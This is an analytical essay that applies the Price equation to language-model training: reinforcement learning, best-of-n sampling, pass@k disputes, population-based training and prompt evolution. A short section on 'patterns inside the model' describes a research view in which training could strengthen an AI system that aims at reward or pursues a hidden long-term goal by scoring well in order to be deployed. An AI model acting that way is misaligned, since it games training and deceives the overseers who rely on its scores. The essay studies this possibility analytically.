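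What a model passes on depends on how it is copied. Copying the file of weights is exact, so it produces no new variation for selection to act on. Hintze also let models copy their own weights with random changes, which made the weights the genome. Twelve populations evolved a copying program that switched off these changes, and then stopped evolving. In another experiment, a new network learned from the outputs of a pre-trained model with 0.6 billion parameters, a form of distillation. After training on two billion tokens (short pieces of text), the student could copy the genome almost perfectly, but it had only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on benchmarks. The same pair of models can therefore show strong heredity for one trait and weak heredity for another.

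### Selection without reproduction

Price's own definition of selection does not require units to reproduce. It covers apples in a basket and stones sorted by a river. Hintze gives the example of bus schedules, which planners often improve by selection although a schedule cannot copy itself. Someone who follows Price can therefore object that the stricter view confuses selection with evolution, of which selection is only one part.

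Defenders of the stricter view can reply that sorting alone soon uses up the existing variation. A shopper choosing among six apples cannot raise the average quality above that of the best apple, which is 6. Reproduction with inherited variation has no such limit, because each improvement becomes the starting point for the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a similar contrast between peppered moths, whose dark form already existed and became more common, and Darwin's finches, which evolved beak shapes their ancestors lacked.

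The reply is a good reason to require reproduction when someone claims that selection has built something new over many generations. Moving traffic between the original variants could never raise the chatbot's flattery rate above B's 30 per cent. To raise it further, the company would have to change the variants, for instance by repeatedly copying B, varying the copies and keeping those that users liked best. But the reply is no reason to reject the selection term of 0.05 for a single update.

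## Whether training is selection among outputs or change within one model

Moving traffic between finished variants changes which model answers a question, but not the models themselves. Training changes a model's weights, so whether it counts as selection is less obvious. The question arises most clearly in reinforcement learning, where a model answers prompts, a program or another model scores the answers, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Such an update is all selection if the units are the possible answers to a prompt, but all transmission if the unit is the model, because the model has a single successor.

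### Reweighting the outputs

Many reinforcement-learning methods reward good answers but penalise the model for drifting from its starting point. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, gives the ideal result of such training. In its simplest form, the new probability of output $y$ is

$$p'(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here $p(y)$ is the old probability, $r(y)$ is the reward, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Dividing by $Z$ makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

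The old probabilities serve as the population shares, and each output descends from the same output before training. Its fitness is therefore $w(y) = p'(y)/p(y) = e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$, which averages 1. The text of an output is the same before and after, so its trait cannot change and the transmission term is zero:

$$\Delta\bar z = \sum_y p'(y)z(y) - \sum_y p(y)z(y) = E(wz) - E(w)E(z) = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z)$$

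Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20 per cent of the time, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $e^{1/\beta} = 6$. Then $Z$ = 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so right answers have a fitness of 6/2 = 3 and wrong ones 1/2 = 0.5, and the share of right answers rises to 60 per cent. If half of the right answers flatter the user but only a quarter of the wrong ones do, the share of flattering answers rises from 30 to 40 per cent. When outputs are the units, this whole increase of 0.10 is due to selection.

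As with the chatbot's flattering and plain answers, the transmission term would be zero however the company had trained the model. The exponential formula adds the falsifiable claim that fitness depends only on reward, so two answers to the same prompt that earn the same reward should become more or less common by the same factor.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling is a literal case of selection among outputs. The model produces n answers, a scoring program picks the one with the highest reward, and the user sees only that answer. If n is 4, the chosen answer has a fitness of 4 and the other three each have a fitness of 0.

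If rewards follow a normal distribution, the best of four answers averages about 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. If another trait and the reward are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, choosing the best answer shifts the trait's average by 0.5 × 1.03, or about 0.51 standard deviations. With 16 answers, the best averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, and the trait shifts by 0.88.

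Best-of-four sampling selects an answer only if the other three score lower. An answer that scores higher than a fraction $F$ of the model's outputs therefore has a fitness of $4F^3$, which is 0.5 at the median and about 2.9 at the 90th percentile. Fitness can never exceed 4, so the sampling makes an answer at most four times as common.

The weights stay the same throughout, so an analyst who treated the model as the unit would have to record a change of 0.51 in a model that had not changed. If the company then trained the model to produce the winning answers directly, users might see the same mix of outputs, but it would now result from a change in the weights.

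### Grouping answers into types

Long outputs are hard to count. If a model gives each token of a 500-token answer a probability of 0.8, the whole answer has a probability below $10^{-48}$, so it is unlikely to be sampled twice. An analyst with access to both models can still calculate $w$ from their probabilities. But to count descendants in samples, the analyst has to group answers into types, such as right and wrong.

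The transmission term returns if the trait varies within a type. In the example above, suppose that flattery among right answers also rises from 50 to 70 per cent. The overall rate is then 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.52. Selection of right answers accounts for 0.10 of the total rise of 0.22, and transmission accounts for the other 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12. Splitting the right answers into flattering and plain ones would make the 0.12 count as selection too.

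Types are less arbitrary if researchers build them in before training. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) did this with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and a form of arithmetic in which invented symbols stand for the numbers 0 to 10. Evaluation problems ask for the result of a series of steps, while inversion problems give the result and ask for the starting number. The researchers first taught the model to work both forwards and backwards, using examples with two to five steps. Working forwards suits evaluation problems and working backwards suits inversion problems, but the model chose between the two strategies at random.

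The model solved 47.0 per cent of harder problems with six to nine steps, and 95.7 per cent after reinforcement learning on problems of that length. Krishnamurthy and colleagues attribute the gain to two processes. Within about 40 training steps, the model learned to match the strategy to the problem, which they call strategy selection. It also improved, more slowly, at carrying out the strategies. Reinforcement learning on the easier problems raised the score only to 60.0 per cent, a gain they attribute to strategy selection alone.

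The figures from Krishnamurthy and colleagues can be used to roughly split the gain into the Price equation's two parts, selection and improvement. Before reinforcement learning, a model that knew only the backward strategy solved 38.9 per cent of the harder inversion problems, and a model that knew only the forward strategy solved 97.1 per cent of the evaluation problems. A model that always matched the strategy to the problem, with those success rates, would average 68 per cent. By this estimate, selection accounts for about 21 of the 49 points gained and improvement for about 28. But the estimate uses success rates from other models, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues regard selection as the larger influence.

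Even this selection disappears if the analyst ignores the kind of problem. The problems were split evenly between the two kinds, so the forward strategy produced about half of the answers both before and after training. Its overall fitness was 1, so a split by strategy alone would count the whole gain as transmission.

### What shared weights do to fitness

Reinforcement learning does not adjust outputs one at a time. In GRPO, a common method, the model gives a group of $G$ answers to each prompt. Each answer has a direction $s_i$ in which the weights would have to move to make it more likely. The method weights that direction by the difference between the answer's reward $r_i$ and the group's mean $\bar r$, divided by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the rewards. In the simplified form given by Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly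 Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, the weights move in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}\, s_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r, s)}{\sigma}$$

The training step is a covariance across a group of outputs, much like a selection term. But it changes weights that the model uses for every prompt, so it also affects outputs that nobody sampled or scored.

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, models what prompts have in common as a set of strategies. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer.) Training changes a strategy's share according to its average success over all prompts, so a strategy can become rarer even on a prompt that no other strategy can solve. Suppose strategy A solves 80 per cent of prompts, B solves the other 20 per cent, and the model uses each half of the time. If training raises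 A's share to 90 per cent, average success rises from 50 to 74 per cent, but success on the prompts that need B falls from 50 to 10 per cent. Right answers to those prompts therefore have a fitness of 0.2 (10/50), although they earn the full reward. Liu proves that no such loss occurs if every prompt has its own policy and training follows the full gradient.

Real models also depart from the reweighting formula. With a reward of 1 or 0, the formula multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor on every prompt, so two problems that a model solves equally often before training should also be solved equally often afterwards. Yang found two problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, that a model solved in 14 of 128 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, the model solved one of them in 105 attempts and the other in none, so right answers had a fitness of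 7.5 on one problem and 0 on the other. Chance does not explain the difference, because the pattern appeared in both halves of the attempts. Yang also found that when models stopped solving a problem, they usually settled on one wrong answer, often their most common mistake before training.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it more likely to produce answers it could already give. The Price equation cannot settle this if the units are outputs. A language model assigns every possible text some probability, however small, so even a completely new skill would count as selection.

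Researchers ask whether the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) could find the answer in a realistic number of attempts. They usually measure this with pass@k, the proportion of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

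Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points with 128 attempts. During one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. The base model also gave high probabilities to the trained model's answers, though this was checked on only two problems. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, raised the share of problems solved at every number of attempts.

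Wen and colleagues object that pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. They counted an answer only if another AI model also judged its reasoning correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every k up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read the reasoning themselves. Of the 25 hardest grade-school problems their base model could solve, it solved 24 with sound reasoning at least once.

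Wen and colleagues' explanation is itself a selection argument. Sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does, so rewarding right answers also makes sound reasoning more common.

Yang questions whether the curves really cross. Among nine public models tested with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer, only one showed a statistically supported crossing, and only narrowly. Token limits distort such comparisons because base models often reach the limit before they answer. With a limit of 32,000 tokens and 1,060 new competition problems, two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model at large k, but two with 7 billion did not. In separate training runs, four versions of GRPO fell behind the base model at about 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, stayed ahead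 of the base model throughout.

Two reports from November 2026 also disagree. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found a loss at large k, whereas Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found a gain on grade-school mathematics. The table gives changes in percentage points after reinforcement learning:

| Source | Model | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang | DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 (k = 128) |
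| Yang | AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 (k = 128) |
| *What Broke & Why* | Qwen3-14B | +2.1 | −3.4 (k = 64) |
| Bangera and Gupta | OLMo-2-1B | +3.3 | +2.4 (k = 256) |

Bangera and Gupta still conclude that the knowledge was already in the base model, since it solved 94.5 per cent of the problems within 256 attempts. They also trained simple detectors to find reasoning mistakes from the model's internal activity, and these worked about equally well at all 13 checkpoints.

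A model's average score can hide which problems it gained and lost in training. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that a model trained with GRPO lost 6.3 per cent of the problems its base model could solve and newly solved 5.4 per cent. Whether a problem counts as newly solved depends on how many attempts the base model gets. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) counts a problem only if the base model completed eight attempts and failed them all, but a model with a 5 per cent chance of success per attempt would fail all eight about two times in three. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), the trained model solved 29 problems that the base model failed when it always chose the most likely next token. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each.

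If a model only needs to give its existing answers in different proportions, another way of changing those proportions might work as well. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning had raised its score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. Making the base model's likelier answers likelier still, without training, did no better than always choosing the likeliest next token. Using the trained model's choice of token only where the two models' first choices differed, at about 4 per cent of positions, recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain from training. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35 per cent.

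These results count against the idea that training only sharpens the base model's output distribution. They don't rule out reweighting by reward, because the sharpening method used no rewards. Single token choices may also be better units than whole answers, since a few tokens redirected everything the base model wrote afterwards.

The best evidence for new abilities comes from Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They invented a programming language based on a puzzle game about sorting robots, so that no model could have seen solutions in training. On one family of 100 test problems, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none in 128 attempts each. A pass-or-fail reward could not help, because when every answer in a group fails, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing. So the researchers first rewarded programs for the proportion of tests they passed,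 then switched to pass or fail. The model wrote complete solutions less than 1 per cent of the time for about 450 more steps, and then its success rate jumped to nearly 100 per cent.

The base model had no success in at least 12,800 attempts, so its average success rate was probably below 1 in 4,000. If the change is counted as selection among outputs, complete solutions therefore have an average fitness of more than 4,000. But rewards for complete solutions could not have started the process, because there were none to reward, so the model had to reach them through partial solutions.

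The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on earlier training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints from pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from general text, and both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. If the model had first studied worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning only sharpened what it could already do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 for three families of models, but it used guidance from a teacher, which adds outside material, as distillation does. New skills can also consist of old parts. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* that models trained on an arithmetic puzzle could solve versions whose solutions had structures absent from training.

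Liu concludes that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning cannot widen the range of problems a model can solve. But Liu assumes that each strategy has a fixed success rate on each prompt, which rules out improvement within strategies. Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained a backward-only model that did improve in this way. Its success on the harder inversion problems rose from 38.9 to 96.0 per cent.

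### Patterns inside the model

Some AI safety researchers predict which motives training will produce using a behavioral selection model, whose units are cognitive patterns. A cognitive pattern is a computation inside an AI system that affects its actions, such as one that makes a cleaning robot reach for rubbish whenever it detects some. These units are smaller than a whole model and less visible than its outputs. A pattern's fitness is its influence in deployment. To estimate this, researchers draw a causal graph that links the actions a pattern leads to, the rewards those actions earn, and the patterns that training strengthens as a result.

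Very different patterns can be equally fit. A coding system might score well because it aims at reward, because it has a long-term goal and needs a good score to be deployed, or because it has many narrow habits that happen to work. All of these could produce the same outputs in training, so an analyst who treats outputs as the units could not tell them apart. The main argument for looking inside the model is that these patterns could lead to very different behavior in deployment. Factors other than fitness also affect which patterns end up in the model. Training cannot strengthen a pattern that never affects any sampled output, and patterns from pretraining may persist even if others would earn more reward.

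The Price equation can divide a change in a model's success rate into selection between ways of reasoning and change within each. Suppose a model reasons about how to get reward in 10 per cent of its attempts, and succeeds in 80 per cent of those but only 40 per cent of the rest. Its overall success rate is 44 per cent. Training raises the share of such attempts to 30 per cent and the two success rates to 90 and 60 per cent, so overall success rises to 69 per cent. Selection between the two ways of reasoning contributes 8 percentage points of the increase, and improvement within them contributes 17.

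This example assumes that each attempt comes from exactly one pattern, but in a real network several may act together. A researcher could measure a pattern's influence by disabling it and seeing how much the system's behaviour changes. Influences measured this way can overlap, however, so they need not add up to 1 as the equation's shares must. The researcher would also need a rule for when a pattern altered by training still counts as a descendant of the old one.

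### When gradient descent matches natural selection

Another argument for treating training as selection is that natural selection and gradient descent can take the same average step. The units in this argument are whole sets of weights. Suppose a parent has weights $\theta$ and its offspring has weights $\theta + m$, where $m$ is a small random mutation. The offspring replaces the parent with probability $\tfrac12 + c\,m\cdot g$, where $g$ is the gradient of performance and $c$ is the strength of selection. The average change in the weights is

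$$E\!\left[m\left(\tfrac12 + c\,m\cdot g\right)\right] = \tfrac12E[m] + c\,E[mm^{\mathsf T}]\,g = c\sigma^2 g$$

The term $\tfrac12E[m]$ is zero because mutations in opposite directions are equally likely, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the mutations in each direction. The result is a gradient step with step size $c\sigma^2$. For example, if a single weight has mutations of +0.1 or −0.1, the slope is 0.5 and $c$ = 1, a helpful mutation survives 55 per cent of the time and a harmful one 45 per cent, so the average step is 0.005.

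The match depends on several conditions:

- The measure of performance stays fixed.
- The weights vary continuously, and their number does not change.
- Mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction.
- An offspring's chance of replacing its parent rises with its advantage in performance.
- Only one parent and its immediate offspring exist at a time.
- Lineages do not mix.

The match can also hold for a larger population if each mutation either spreads to every member or dies out before the next one appears. If many mutations circulate at once, the match instead requires lineages to mix thoroughly, as they do in sexual reproduction. Real populations depart from these conditions. For instance, an organism's fitness often depends on what others are doing, and populations split into species.

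Even when the conditions hold, only the average direction is sure to match. Mutations send individual steps in random directions, whereas the noise in gradient descent usually comes from the choice of training data. Step length can also differ. If selection accepts every improvement and rejects every change for the worse, however small, the average step is as long on a gentle slope as on a steep one, whereas plain gradient descent takes longer steps on steeper slopes.

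More importantly, natural selection requires rejected offspring, and gradient descent produces none. Frank's law for a single vector has the same gap. The match also does not support treating outputs as units, because the competitors are whole sets of weights.

### An experiment to test the two accounts

An experiment can test whether reward determines the fitness of outputs and measure how much of the gain comes from change within types of answer, but it cannot show which units are correct. The arithmetic problems in *Select and Improve* would suit such an experiment because the strategies are known in advance.

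Before reinforcement learning, researchers would record how often the model uses each strategy on each kind of problem. They would also write the opening of some solutions for it, working either forwards or backwards, to measure how well it carries out each strategy when it has no choice. They would then train one copy of the model. For a comparison that changes the mix of answers by selection alone, they would draw many answers from the original model and resample them with weights proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, choosing $\beta$ so that the resampled answers are as accurate as the trained copy's.

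The two sets should then differ if reward is not the only cause. Before training, models with only one strategy solved about 10.7 per cent of the harder inversion problems by forward reasoning and 38.9 per cent by backward reasoning. If the original model has the same success rates and uses each strategy half of the time, and the problems are about equally hard, forward solutions make up 10.7 / (10.7 + 38.9), or about 22 per cent, of its right answers. Resampling gives all right answers to a problem the same fitness, so that proportion should stay at about 22 per cent. If training instead selects whole strategies, forward solutions should almost disappear.

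The published results favour selection of strategies. After training on the harder problems, the mixed model solved 94.1 per cent of the inversion problems. It could not have done so if it still often worked forwards, unless its forward reasoning had improved greatly. That seems unlikely, because the forward-only model still solved only 11.0 per cent after the same training. Forward solutions therefore probably made up about 1 per cent of the right answers, far below the 22 per cent expected from reweighting by reward.

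Success on the solutions that the researchers started would show how much each strategy had improved. Resampling cannot produce that improvement. The researchers could also leave one kind of problem out of training to isolate the effect of shared weights. Answers to those problems would earn no rewards, so any lasting change in them would have to come through the weights.

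## Populations of checkpoints, prompts and agent programs

When gradient descent changes a model's weights, nothing records which old answer a new answer came from, so the analyst has to assume a mapping. The analyst can assume less with software that keeps several checkpoints, prompts or programs at once, copies some and discards others, because such software can store the parent of every copy. The analyst still has to decide what the copies inherit and when to count them.

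### Price's theorem in evolutionary computation

Genetic algorithms, an early example, search for a good solution by breeding candidates represented as strings of symbols. Better strings get more offspring, which the program makes by recombining and mutating the parents. Many researchers explained the method's success with John Holland's 1975 Schema Theorem, according to which short patterns with above-average scores become more common.

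Altenberg (1995), in *The Schema Theorem and Price’s Theorem*, objected that a pattern can spread without the search getting any better. His counterexample is a needle-in-a-haystack function, where one string scores highly and all the others score equally badly. Selection favours the high-scoring string, but recombination mostly turns it into low-scoring ones. Suppose one string in ten scores 11 and the rest score 1, strings leave offspring in proportion to their scores, and every offspring scores 1. The selection term is +4.5 and the transmission term is −5.5, so the mean score falls from 2 to 1.

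Altenberg showed that the Schema Theorem is Price's theorem applied to one trait, whether a string contains a given pattern. A more useful trait is whether a string scores above a high threshold. A genetic algorithm does better than random search only if its offspring exceed that threshold more often than random strings do. This can happen because its operators tend to produce such strings whoever the parents are, or because fitter parents produce more offspring above the threshold.

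Since offspring can have two parents, Altenberg made the mated pair the unit of reproduction. Let $\delta_{jk}$ be the average trait of the offspring of parents $j$ and $k$, minus the average of the two parents. With random mating and a mean fitness of 1,

$$\Delta\bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathrm{Cov}(w_j w_k,\, \delta_{jk}) + E(\delta_{jk})$$

This is the same three-part equation, with a pair's fitness equal to the product of its members' fitnesses. The cross term is positive if fitter pairs have offspring that improve more on their parents.

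Altenberg also pointed out that biologists use "fitness" for a type's actual contribution to the next generation, whereas programmers had come to use it for the score they want to raise. The two differ whenever a program leaves a high-scoring candidate uncopied, and only the biologists' meaning fits the Price equation.

### Splitting the transmission term by operator

Potter, Bassett and De Jong, in *Visualizing Evolvability with Price’s Equation*, gave each operator, such as crossover (recombination) or mutation, its own part of the transmission term:

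$$\Delta\bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \sum_j E(w\,\Delta_j z)$$

Here $\Delta_j z$ is the change in the average trait of a unit's children when operator $j$ acts on them.

Bassett, Potter and De Jong (2004) then used this equation to compare two kinds of mutation in *Looking Under the EA Hood with Price's Equation*. They ran an evolutionary algorithm on a standard test function with 30 variables. The function's second-best peak lies far from its best one, so a search can easily settle in the wrong place. The algorithm used 500 parents and 1,000 offspring per generation, with a crossover rate of 0.6. Mutation added a random number to every variable. The standard deviation of these numbers stayed at 1 in 100 runs and adapted during the search in another 100.

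Both versions reliably reached the best peak, and the one with fixed mutation got there sooner. In that version, the average effects of crossover and mutation were both close to zero. This doesn't rule out a contribution from either operator, because an operator can supply the variation that selection acts on without changing the average. When Bassett and colleagues plotted one standard deviation around each average, the upper edge of crossover's band closely followed the curve for selection, while mutation's band was very narrow. Crossover was therefore producing most of the exceptional offspring, at least early on.

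In the adaptive version, mutations clearly lowered scores on average, although their effects varied enough to produce some improvements. The spread of crossover's effects also stayed high until about generation 50. Bassett and colleagues inferred that crossover was repairing the damage from mutation, which would explain the slower search.

Counting a child of crossover once for each parent gives it twice the weight of a child with one parent. Suppose a new population consists of a crossover child that scores 18 and a mutated copy that scores 20. The population mean is 19, but the average over parent-child links is (18 + 18 + 20) / 3, or about 18.7. The Price equation's terms can therefore add up to something other than the actual change in the population's mean score.

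An operator's average effect also depends on when the analyst counts the children. Suppose all parents score 10, mutation adds or subtracts 2 with equal probability, and the program keeps the better half of the children. If the analyst counts the children at birth, they average 10, so mutation has no average effect and the cull contributes a selection term of +2. If the analyst counts only the survivors, the selection term is zero because the parents all had the same score, and the analysis attributes the +2 to mutation.

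Users of evolutionary algorithms usually care about the best individuals, not the average one. *Applying Price's Equation to Survival Selection*, by Bassett, Potter and De Jong, applies the equation to survivors, which automatically captures the upper tail of the distribution when the algorithm selects among offspring after birth.

### Checkpoints that overwrite one another

Population-based training combines this kind of selection with ordinary training. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) trained groups of networks side by side. Each network had its own hyperparameters, which are settings that control training, such as the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. In one version, the program periodically replaced the weights and hyperparameters of a network in the bottom 20 per cent with those of a random network in the top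 20 per cent. It then changed the copied hyperparameters slightly, for instance by multiplying each by 0.8 or 1.2, and training continued. With 40 networks learning to play games in a 3D environment, the method raised average performance from 93 to 106 per cent of the human level.

For a small example, take four checkpoints that each gain 0.05 in training, after which the best overwrites the worst:

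| Score before training | Score after training | Copies kept | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 0.85 | 2 | 2 |

The mean rises from 0.65 to 0.775. The selection term is (0.60 + 0.70 + 2 × 0.80) / 4 − 0.65 = 0.075. The transmission term is 0.05, because every surviving line gained that much.

This calculation traces descent through the weights. An analyst who traced it through the four machines instead would find no selection, since each machine holds one checkpoint before and after. The machine that held the worst checkpoint would seem to have improved by 0.35, and the analyst would attribute the whole rise of 0.125 to transmission. This mistake is easy to make when software logs scores by machine or "worker".

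Now suppose that the program uses the trained scores to pick the winner but copies only its starting weights, and resets every surviving line to its own starting weights. The next population starts at 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.80, with a mean of 0.725. The selection term is still 0.075, but the transmission term is zero because the offspring don't inherit what the checkpoints learned.

Learning can affect selection even when offspring do not inherit what was learned. If the weakest checkpoint had gained 0.40 instead of 0.05, it would have finished first, at 0.90, and its starting weights would have replaced those of the checkpoint that began at 0.60. The mean starting score would then fall by 0.025, but the new population would score higher after the same training. Biologists call this influence of learning on evolution the Baldwin effect.

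### Inheriting weights and inheriting settings

Jaderberg and colleagues illustrated the value of inherited learning with two workers that each had to reduce two numbers from 0.9 to 0. The score was 1.2 minus the sum of the squares, so it started at −0.42. Each worker's training signal responded to only one of the numbers, and each worker got stuck at a score of about 0.4 when trained alone. The researchers had the weaker worker copy the stronger one's numbers every four steps and slightly change its direction. The pair reached the maximum score of 1.2, and most of the improvement came from copying. If a copy had inherited only the starting numbers, it would have restarted with both at 0.9.

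In their experiments with games, copying only weights gave some improvement, but copying and adjusting the hyperparameters as well worked best.

Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, tested the method on reinforcement learning with language models. They trained eight copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on logic puzzles, starting from either carefully tuned or deliberately poor hyperparameters. The table gives the average test accuracy of the eight models, in per cent, over the last fifth of training:

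| Method | Tuned settings | Poor settings |
|---|---|---|
| Eight independent models | 75.4 | 40.9 |
| Copying, with fixed settings | 77.7 | 70.1 |
| Copying, with changing settings | 77.6 | 76.4 |

With poor settings, the independent models improved at first and then got much worse. The one with the best validation score averaged only 45.9 per cent on the test, so copying it over the other seven at the end would have produced a selection term of 5 points. Copying throughout training made a difference of 29 points, even though all eight models had the same settings and differed only by chance. Most of that difference must have come from what the copies learned, or avoided losing, after each replacement. The Price equation counts that later learning as transmission, although it would not have happened without selection.

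Xu and colleagues also took the settings that another population had reached by the end of training, combined them into one fixed configuration and used it to train eight fresh models. These models did better than models trained with the original settings but worse than the population. The final settings therefore did not explain all of the population's advantage. The comparison does not isolate the effect of inherited weights, because the fresh models also lacked the population's changing schedule of settings.

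The parent can depend on the trait. When Xu and colleagues' program replaced a model, the new model took all its weights from the donor, but each hyperparameter was equally likely to come from the donor or the replaced model. The donor is therefore the natural parent for test accuracy, but the parent for the learning rate may be the replaced model, even though the program erased its weights.

### The counting interval

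Suppose two checkpoints both start at 0.50, one gains 0.10 while the other gains nothing, and the program copies the better one over the other. Both end at 0.60. If the Price equation is applied once, from start to finish, the whole rise of 0.10 falls in the transmission term. The copied checkpoint has a fitness of 2 and the overwritten one has a fitness of 0, but their starting scores were equal, so the covariance between fitness and score is zero.

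An analyst who also counts the population just before copying gets a different split, with half of the same rise attributed to selection. Training raises the mean from 0.50 to 0.55, which is transmission, and copying raises it from 0.55 to 0.60, which is selection.

The difference is the cross term. If unit $i$ gains $g_i$ in training before the program copies it, the two counts are

$$\Delta\bar z = \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + E(w\,g)}_{\text{counted once}} = \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z + g) + E(g)}_{\text{counted before and after copying}}$$

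and $\mathrm{Cov}(w, g)$, here 0.05, moves from transmission to selection. The second count has the same form as Okasha's preferred version of the equation. Population-based training supplies the value that version needs for units without descendants, because the program trains and scores the losers before it overwrites them.

Networks with random initial weights all perform about equally badly, so if an analyst compares only the first and last populations of a training run, the selection term for performance will be close to zero, even if one starting network is the ancestor of all the final ones. If the analyst instead counts selection at every copying event, it could account for a large part of the same improvement.

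Counting at every event is harder when the models are not synchronized. Xu and colleagues let each model train at its own pace and compared models that had used the same amount of computing time, so no single moment separates one generation from the next. A replacement could also come from a saved record of an earlier checkpoint. If the program made that record before the interval began and has since overwritten the checkpoint, the new model has no parent in the starting population. The analyst can solve this by counting the saved records as units.

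Changing the copying interval produces different models, whereas changing the counting interval only divides the same training history differently and can be done after training ends. Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, argue that frequent copying favors short-term gains. Lowering the learning rate often improves performance at once, so networks with low rates replace the others, and the population then lacks the larger steps needed to find a better solution. Repeated copying also makes the networks more alike.

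Their remedy was to divide 32 networks into four groups, the slowest of which made replacements 50 times less often than the fastest. A group could take both weights and settings from a slower group, but only weights from a faster one, to avoid importing settings that worked only in the short term. On simulated movement tasks, this gave better long-term results than standard population-based training.

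### Prompts and programs that a language model edits

Prompts can form populations too. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that improves an AI system's prompts without changing any weights. It picks a prompt from a pool and tries it on a few tasks. A language model reads the results, including any error messages, and rewrites the prompt. If the new version scores higher on the same tasks, the program adds it to the pool and records its parent. On six benchmarks, the program beat the reinforcement-learning method GRPO by an average of 6 per cent.

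The parent stays in the pool, so it counts as one of its own descendants. Suppose a pool contains prompts scoring 0.50 and 0.60, and the model rewrites the better one into a prompt scoring 0.75. The mean rises from 0.55 to about 0.617. The 0.60 prompt has two descendants (itself and its child) and the 0.50 prompt has one, so their relative fitnesses are 4/3 and 2/3. The selection term is about 0.017 and the transmission term is 0.05.

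The result changes if the population includes only potential parents. GEPA picks parents from the prompts that do best on at least one validation task, leaving out any that another prompt dominates. The excluded prompts remain in the pool (*AdaGEPA*, 2026). If the new prompt beats both old ones on every task, it is the only potential parent left. The mean among potential parents then rises by 0.20, from 0.55 to 0.75, with selection contributing 0.05 and transmission 0.15.

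In both counts, the model's rewriting belongs to the transmission term, just as a random mutation would, so the Price equation does not separate deliberate improvements from lucky accidents. One way to tell them apart is to average the effects of all the edits the model proposed. If random changes are as likely to hurt as to help, their average effect is zero or worse, whereas edits informed by an understanding of the task should help on average.

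A record of only the successful edits cannot provide that evidence. In the prompt search of *What Should the Reflector See?* (2026), a language model writes five new versions of each parent, and in most variants of the method only the best one gets a full test, provided it beats the parent. Suppose the five edits change the score by −0.10, −0.05, 0, +0.05 and +0.10. Their average effect is zero, so the +0.10 gain comes from choosing among them, but a log containing only the winner would make it look like the average effect of editing.

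The first comparison in that search uses only three examples per new version, so luck also affects the result. If every answer is either right or wrong and every prompt, old or new, has a 50 per cent success rate, a new version beats its parent on three examples about 34 per cent of the time. With five independent comparisons, at least one new version would seem better than its parent about 88 per cent of the time, so the full test that follows is essential.

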